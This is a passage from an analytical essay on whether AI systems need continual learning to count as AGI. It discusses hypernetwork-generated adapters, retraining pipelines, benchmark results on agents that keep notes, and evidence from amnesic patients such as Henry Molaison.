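*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sakana AI trains the separate network mentioned earlier, a hypernetwork, to turn a document into an adapter in a single pass. During training, one copy of a language model reads a document and answers questions about it, while another copy answers them without the document. The hypernetwork reads the document and learns to produce an adapter that makes the second copy's answers match the first's. After training, it can produce an adapter for a document it has never seen in less than a second.

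On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its context. In a simpler test, it recalled a four-digit number hidden in a long document almost perfectly up to about 40,000 tokens, although the model could normally read only 8,000. Because the model did not have to hold the text in its context, a 128,000-token document took less than 50 megabytes of extra memory instead of more than 12 gigabytes.

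The adapter evidently stored information from the document, but the missing 17.5% could matter a great deal in a contract. The model was also small, with about 2 billion weights. *Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion. Given the correct text so far, the adapted model predicted the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 points better than the original model. The original was therefore already right on more than 60% of tokens with no access to the document. The developers describe the system as a basis for further work and plan to measure next whether the adapters help with real tasks.

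*vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to let an agent change its weights in response to spoken-style corrections from a supervisor. Systems of this kind can store an adapter's content as ordinary text and generate the weight changes only when needed. Such a system changes its weights during use, so strictly speaking it isn't a fixed-model planner. But a text file may be all it keeps from one day to the next, as in the note-keeping case. Loading the file through an adapter rather than the context affects speed and perhaps how well the model uses the file, but not what information about earlier days is still available to the system.

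### Retraining by the developer

Companies can also retrain their models on data from use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has reported doing this every few hours, using data on how people respond to its model's suggestions. If programmers keep rejecting certain kinds of suggestions in the morning, the version they use in the evening may make fewer of them.

Such a model is still a fixed-model planner between updates. If its successive versions count as a single system, that system's knowledge changes over a week, but it is hard to say whether the system or the company is doing the learning.

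Whether learning would continue if the developers all went on holiday for a month is a better test than how often the model is updated. A pipeline that collected results, trained on them, checked the new version and released it without anyone's help would pass. It would then be reasonable to count the pipeline as part of the system, as Burnell and colleagues do with built-in tools. If staff chose new training data every hour, they would still be deciding what the model learned. If engineers have to decide what went wrong and how to correct it, the company is doing a large part of the learning.

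The fact that engineers designed the pipeline doesn't by itself make the learning theirs. People didn't design the way their own brains learn either, and nobody concludes that evolution does their learning for them. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts agents into tiers. At the lowest, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when it updates. At the next, the agent makes those decisions itself and checks what it has learned. The paper places current products such as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, at the lowest tier, but finds some signs of the next because agents can already choose what to put in their notes.

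In their 2026 paper, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik propose an architecture with one system that learns from observation and another that learns by acting. A third would switch between them according to signals the machine generates itself. A child makes this kind of switch without instructions when they watch someone tie a knot, try it, fail and go back to watching. Engineers currently decide when a model moves from one kind of training to another. The paper doesn't show that the proposed machine would outperform a fixed model with good notes.

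Even a fully automatic pipeline may not learn what an individual customer needs. Cursor trains a shared model on many people's reactions, so the model will pick up preferences that most programmers share. If one small firm has an unusual rule about naming files, its few rejections will hardly affect the model, but a note in the firm's project would solve the problem at once. A system could use retraining for widely shared lessons and notes for local ones.

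### Six months on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that AI systems need to learn on the job. In 2025 he argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared a language model to a saxophone student who gets one attempt before a teacher sends them away and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student. No student would learn to play well just from reading the notes, however good they became.

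The analogy is strongest for physical skills, which are hard to put into words. It is less convincing for office work, where people learn a lot from manuals, old emails and colleagues' advice. It is also weaker because the next student is a beginner, while a language model starts each session with everything it learned in training.

Patel sets out the opposing case himself in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that a new employee isn't worth the cost for the first six months. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it might become as useful as the employee does, without any change to its weights. Training needs far more data than a person does, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The user needs the model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at that.

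The words an employee hears or reads in six months would take up roughly 12 million tokens of context, six times the capacity of Gemini 1.5 Pro. This assumes 150 words a minute for eight hours a day over 125 working days, or 9 million words, at four tokens for every three words. The true figure could be much smaller, since most of what an employee hears is irrelevant or repeated. It could also be much larger, because people learn from what they see on screens and in meetings, and video uses far more tokens than text. Fitting six months of words into a context may therefore be possible, but the system would still have to find the right ones and combine them.

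In one of his replies, Patel quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a model may get worse at long contexts if it trained on short ones. Patel infers that skills practised on short tasks may not transfer to long ones, let alone to building a company. But he admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and if short training contexts are the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on longer ones.

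He also argues that some skills are hard to train in advance because nobody can practise them thousands of times under identical conditions. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming problem, each on its own copy of the code. But Amazon would block them if they all tested its checkout page, although a developer could build an imitation of the site. There is no adequate imitation for winning a court case or starting a business. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed. A system would have to learn such work from very few examples, most of them ambiguous.

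This is the stronger part of his case, but it supports the need for efficient learning more than the need for weight changes. A model that had learned in training how to learn quickly could do so within a long session, as the best models did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Patel calls this possibility an open question, but answers that the lessons would then be lost unless they got back into the weights. For a single employer, though, a good archive might keep enough of them. Weight changes matter more if a developer wants a model to improve everywhere from what it learns at thousands of companies, because no context could hold all of that and the companies would not want to share their records.

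Jerry Tworek, a former head of research at OpenAI, makes an argument similar to Patel's. He says a model that gets stuck on a problem has no good way to learn from the failure and get unstuck, and he wouldn't call it AGI until it could. Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that even a human being isn't an AGI if the term means already knowing how to do every job, because people rely on continual learning. He imagined releasing a system like a very able 15-year-old, which would then learn a profession by practising it. On this view, a planner with complete but fixed professional knowledge lacks the ability that matters, which is learning on the job.

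Amodei thinks lasting learning may be unnecessary for most of what people want from AI. He expects broad training to supply much of what an employee picks up at work, and long contexts to supply a good deal of the rest. He also thinks there is a fair chance that developers will solve continual learning anyway within a year or two. He and Patel disagree mainly about how well training on some tasks prepares a model for others, which experiments can test. Both also have a stake in the answer, since Amodei heads a company that sells models with fixed weights and Patel has publicly argued for longer timelines.

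Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas made the most specific prediction, that continual learning would have a satisfying solution in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, no public result clearly meets it. Researchers were still presenting generated adapters as early work in October and November, and the leading commercial models still relied on contexts, notes and new releases. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* tested agents that kept notes and skills, and even the best had a great deal of trouble. That weakens the case for calling the problem close to solved, which someone content with good notes might do because "satisfying" is a loose standard.

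### Agents doing professional work

More than 50 experts helped write the exam's 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task has five levels, each a separate assignment for the same role, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, for example on a client's preferences, a file the agent produced or a mistake it should now avoid. All the agents had fixed weights but could keep notes and skills from task to task.

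The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the levels. These figures include a second attempt with feedback after a failed submission, which typically added 5.3 percentage points. That gain comes from feedback and a retry on the same assignment, so it doesn't measure whether lessons carried over to the next one.

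The low totals don't prove poor learning either. Because a failure ends the task, an agent that fails at the first level scores zero on the other four without attempting them. An agent that passed 75% of the levels it reached and never improved would finish all five levels in about 24% of tasks and pass about 46% of levels overall, which is very close to the best system's results. The best system may have learned nothing useful from level to level, or it may have learned while the levels got harder by about the same amount. Running the agents again with their notes erased after each level would help distinguish these possibilities.

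Evidence from real workplaces is even harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours in its own research work had needed human intervention. A person may step in because the agent cannot learn on the job, but also because the instructions were unclear, the agent lacked permission to use a computer, or it made an ordinary planning mistake. A system with perfect memory would still need some of that help. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents failed outright.

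Counting repeated interventions would be more informative. If an engineer tells an agent on Monday that a certain test must run before any change to the code, and has to repeat this on Thursday, the agent has not retained the lesson. A new correction on Thursday would not show this, because the agent may still have learned from Monday's. A company could record which corrections recur, and compare agents that keep notes with otherwise identical agents that don't. OpenAI's figure does not separate new corrections from repeated ones, so it can't show how much of the human help a better memory would have made unnecessary.

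## Evidence from people who cannot form new memories

People with anterograde amnesia can no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but they may remember life before the injury well. An agent that needs the same correction again a few days later resembles them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a language model's loss of everything it learned in a conversation as "a computational form of anterograde amnesia". *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* uses a person with amnesia to estimate how employable a model without memory would be. Such a person could do simple office tasks by consulting instructions, but almost every job, even data entry, has difficulties that people learn to handle by doing it.

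Both essays treat amnesia as a picture of what current systems lack. The same comparison can also support an argument in the planner's favour:

1. After a brain operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could store almost no new memories of facts or events.
2. He was still generally intelligent.
3. So general intelligence does not require the ability to store such memories.
4. So a planner that cannot store them might still be AGI.

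The argument is meant to remove only one objection, so a planner could still fall short of AGI in other ways. It also depends heavily on what Molaison could and could not do.

### Henry Molaison's operation

Molaison wound electric motors for a living until epilepsy left him unable to work. On 1 September 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including about half of each hippocampus, a structure deep in the lobe. Molaison had more than 50 major seizures a year before the operation and about one every two or three years afterwards.

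Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the result in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). When Milner examined Molaison in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. He had been talking to another doctor just before entering the room, but denied that anyone had spoken to him. Once he turned to a new test, he could not recall the previous one. Yet his score on a standard intelligence test was higher than before the operation.

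*Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports a further rise, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives two later scores. The average person scores about 100 on both scales in the table.

| When | Intelligence quotient | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|
| August 1953, before the operation | 104 | Not reported |
| 1955 | 112 | 67 |
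| 1962 | 118 | 64 |
| Age 44 | 116 | Not reported |
| Age 71–72 | 112 | Not reported |

The operation probably didn't make him cleverer. Milner and colleagues thought he might have improved because he was having fewer minor seizures, which had interrupted him as often as 12 times in one two-hour testing session before the operation. Researchers disagree about whether the operation left his language intact. One group found his vocabulary and grammar normal for his age and education, while *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* describes deficits. But he still understood complex sentences and got the point of jokes.

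His amnesia was permanent. In 1966, during a stay in a research hospital in Boston, he rang for the night nurse on three nights to ask where he was and how he had got there. "Every day is alone in itself," he said. After his father died in 1967, he took a sheltered job that included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames. After six months of being driven there each day, he could not describe the work, the building or the route.

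### What Molaison could still learn

In 1962 Molaison took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the unstated rule keeps changing. He completed all six stages without difficulty, which a planner in the no-learning case could not have done. He seldom kept using an old rule, perhaps because he soon forgot any method that had stopped working. Afterwards he assumed that he had followed one rule throughout.

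Milner had also found that Molaison could learn a new skill and retain it for days. She gave him a star drawn as a double outline and asked him to trace a line between the two outlines while he could see his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the mirror reverses the directions in which the hand has to move. Molaison became faster and made fewer errors within each day and over three days of practice, although he remembered nothing about the earlier sessions. A later study found that he retained the skill for nearly a year.

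Practice helped him far less when he had to remember a sequence. Healthy people of similar age and intelligence learned a maze with 28 choice points in fewer than 25 attempts, but Molaison showed no improvement in 215. Milner and colleagues then covered most of the board, leaving a route short enough for him to hold in mind at once. He needed 155 attempts to complete this route three times in a row without a mistake. He remembered much of it six days later, but this memory didn't help him with a slightly longer section of the same maze.

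He also learned some facts, mostly through years of repetition. In 1966 he drew an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the operation, and he could still draw it in 1977, three years after moving out. *Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia* (O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin, 2004) tested his knowledge of people who had become famous since 1953. When he was given only a first name and asked for whatever surname came to mind, he gave the famous one for 12 of 35 people. When he was also given a description of each person, he got 23.

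Molaison might have produced a surname only because he had often heard it with the first name. To find out whether he knew anything about these people, O'Kane and colleagues asked him to pick out famous names from pairs and explain why each person was famous. He chose correctly about 88% of the time, and for a third of the names he recognised, he gave a fact that identified the person. He called John Glenn "the first rocketeer", for example. He gave about half as many details as healthy people of his age, and some were wrong, such as his belief that Glenn had gone to the moon. But the experiment is good evidence that he had learned some facts, and could consciously recall them, decades after he lost the ability to remember the events of his day.

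It is less clear how his brain managed this. O'Kane and colleagues think that what was left of his hippocampus had lost its main input and no longer worked, so the learning must have depended on other tissue. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* estimates less damage and notes that nobody determined whether the remaining half worked. The fact that he learned matters more to the argument about AGI than which part of his brain was responsible.

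Molaison was therefore closer to the no-carry-over case, with a very short session, and is not an example of the no-learning case. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, a paper on famous neurological patients, states that he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds. A language model's context lasts for the whole session. In the long run, though, Molaison retained more than a chatbot without a memory feature, because he kept his skill at mirror drawing.

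Molaison also differed from a note-keeping agent, because he acquired a skill without remembering that he had practised it. A note-keeping agent can have a complete record of 100 attempts at a task and be no better at it, unless its notes include what to do differently. So the first premise is true only of one kind of memory. Molaison's case suggests that much of a person's intelligence can survive the loss of most new memories for facts and events, but it provides no evidence about a mind that has lost every form of lasting learning.

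### Growing up with amnesia

Molaison's intelligence may have been left over from 27 years of normal learning. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three younger patients who had much less time to learn before their injuries. Brain injuries had damaged the hippocampus on both sides, at birth in one patient, by age four in another and at age nine in the third. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, but they attended ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

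The child injured at birth could not have learned a language beforehand, so whatever kept these patients from remembering events did not stop them from learning word meanings or school material. Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues proposed that memory for events depends fully on the hippocampus, but that people can learn facts without it. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) thought the proposal made good sense. A later series of 11 patients, injured around birth or during childhood, also had poor memory for events and fairly good factual knowledge, whatever their age at injury.

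The separation may not be complete. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of patients with small injuries confined to the hippocampus, who also had trouble learning new facts. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) distinguishes amnesia that begins early in life from amnesia that begins in adulthood. Molaison learned far fewer facts after his operation than these children did, and a young brain may compensate for damage in ways that an adult's cannot. *Medial Temporal Lobe Amnesia* (Bayley and Squire, 2002) concludes that E.P., an adult with extensive damage, gradually acquired factual information through a form of memory that does not involve conscious recall.

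These findings suggest that lasting memory consists of several abilities, and that a system can have some without the others. A tester who asked one of the three children only what had happened at breakfast might conclude that the child stored nothing, even though a school exam would show years of learning. A tester could make the same mistake with an AI system, so a test of storage has to cover facts and skills as well as events.

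However, the children's cases don't support counting a planner that retains nothing as AGI. The children came to match able adults in some respects because they kept learning at school every day, slowly and for years, in the ways they still could. A fixed-model planner's slow learning stopped at release.

### Imagining a scene and planning

The second premise depends partly on whether the patients could still plan. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues reported an experiment that raised doubts about whether such patients could. They asked five patients with hippocampal damage and ten healthy people to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay, and describe them in detail. Four of the five patients gave much poorer descriptions, with separate sights and sounds that did not fit together into a single place. The fifth did as well as the healthy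 group and may have had some working hippocampal tissue left.

If remembering an event and imagining one use the same brain systems, damage to those systems could weaken both. To plan how to move a sofa through a narrow hallway, a person has to picture the two together, much as the robot-arm planner predicts the scene after each movement. If the patients' ability to imagine was damaged, they were worse planners than their intelligence scores suggest, and their amnesia does not show what a mind that plans well but has no lasting memory would be like.

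Five patients are too few to settle the matter, and later results conflict. In 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues found that patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events in about as much detail as healthy people. They suggested that damage elsewhere in the brain might explain the earlier result. That same year, a team that included Hassabis found that a man amnesic since early life could imagine scenes normally. Describing a beach also measures planning only indirectly, since it involves no goal or choice between actions.

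Molaison and another severely amnesic patient failed to learn the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle requires planning, but they may have failed to improve with practice because they forgot their earlier attempts, so the result doesn't show that either man planned badly.

Even if the 2007 finding is right, it is about the human brain. An engineer can build the part of a machine that predicts the future separately from the part that stores the past. The robot-arm planner, for example, predicts without storing anything.

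### What an intelligence test leaves out

The evidence for the second premise is mostly Molaison's test scores. The tests consist of short tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks, explaining what two things have in common or doing arithmetic. A person can finish these without remembering anything from the day before, so scores could stay high even if the ability to learn disappeared. Molaison's memory quotient of 64 shows that he had largely lost that ability.

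Another of Milner's patients, K.M., shows how much intelligence tests can miss. Surgeons had removed the front of both his frontal lobes to treat epilepsy. *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of research on intelligence, reports that his IQ rose from 83 before the operation to 94 after it. Yet when Milner gave him the card-sorting test many years later, he often kept following a rule after it had stopped working, which Molaison seldom did. The psychologist Donald Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield concluded that the available tests could not reveal the effects of such injuries. They proposed studying how patients learned in social situations, adapted to drastic changes and organised their own affairs.

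By that standard Molaison was severely disabled. His mother looked after him, and he could find his way only within two or three blocks of home. When researchers drove him back from Boston in 1966, he confidently directed them to the street where he had lived before the operation. An AI system with his profile would do well on many short tests but could not hold most jobs that depend on learning at work.

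### Does it matter that he was a person?

Another reason people readily call Molaison intelligent may be that he was human and human beings normally learn, even though an operation had taken away most of his own ability to do so. Similarly, a dog that has lost a leg still belongs to a four-legged species, and we describe its condition as an injury. A planner that was never able to learn after release belongs to no kind that normally learns. If the second premise means that people with amnesia are generally intelligent in this sense, the argument does not carry over to machines.

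The reply is that whether a system counts as AGI should depend on its present abilities, not its history. Imagine two identical machines. Engineers built one without lasting memory and the other with a memory that they later disconnected for good. From now on, the two will give the same answers and make the same mistakes. It would be odd to call only one of them AGI, especially if the term is meant to tell people what a system can do.

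That reply seems right for a definition based on ability, but it weakens the argument. If the planner's history and kind don't count, neither do Molaison's. That leaves his present abilities, and he remembered almost no new events and learned new facts very slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues, who require full marks for long-term memory storage, would not rate that profile as matching a well-educated adult. Someone who finds this too harsh can adopt a lower standard that requires only reasoning and general knowledge. Molaison would then qualify, and so might a planner that forgets everything between sessions, but the reason would be the lower standard rather than the evidence from his case.
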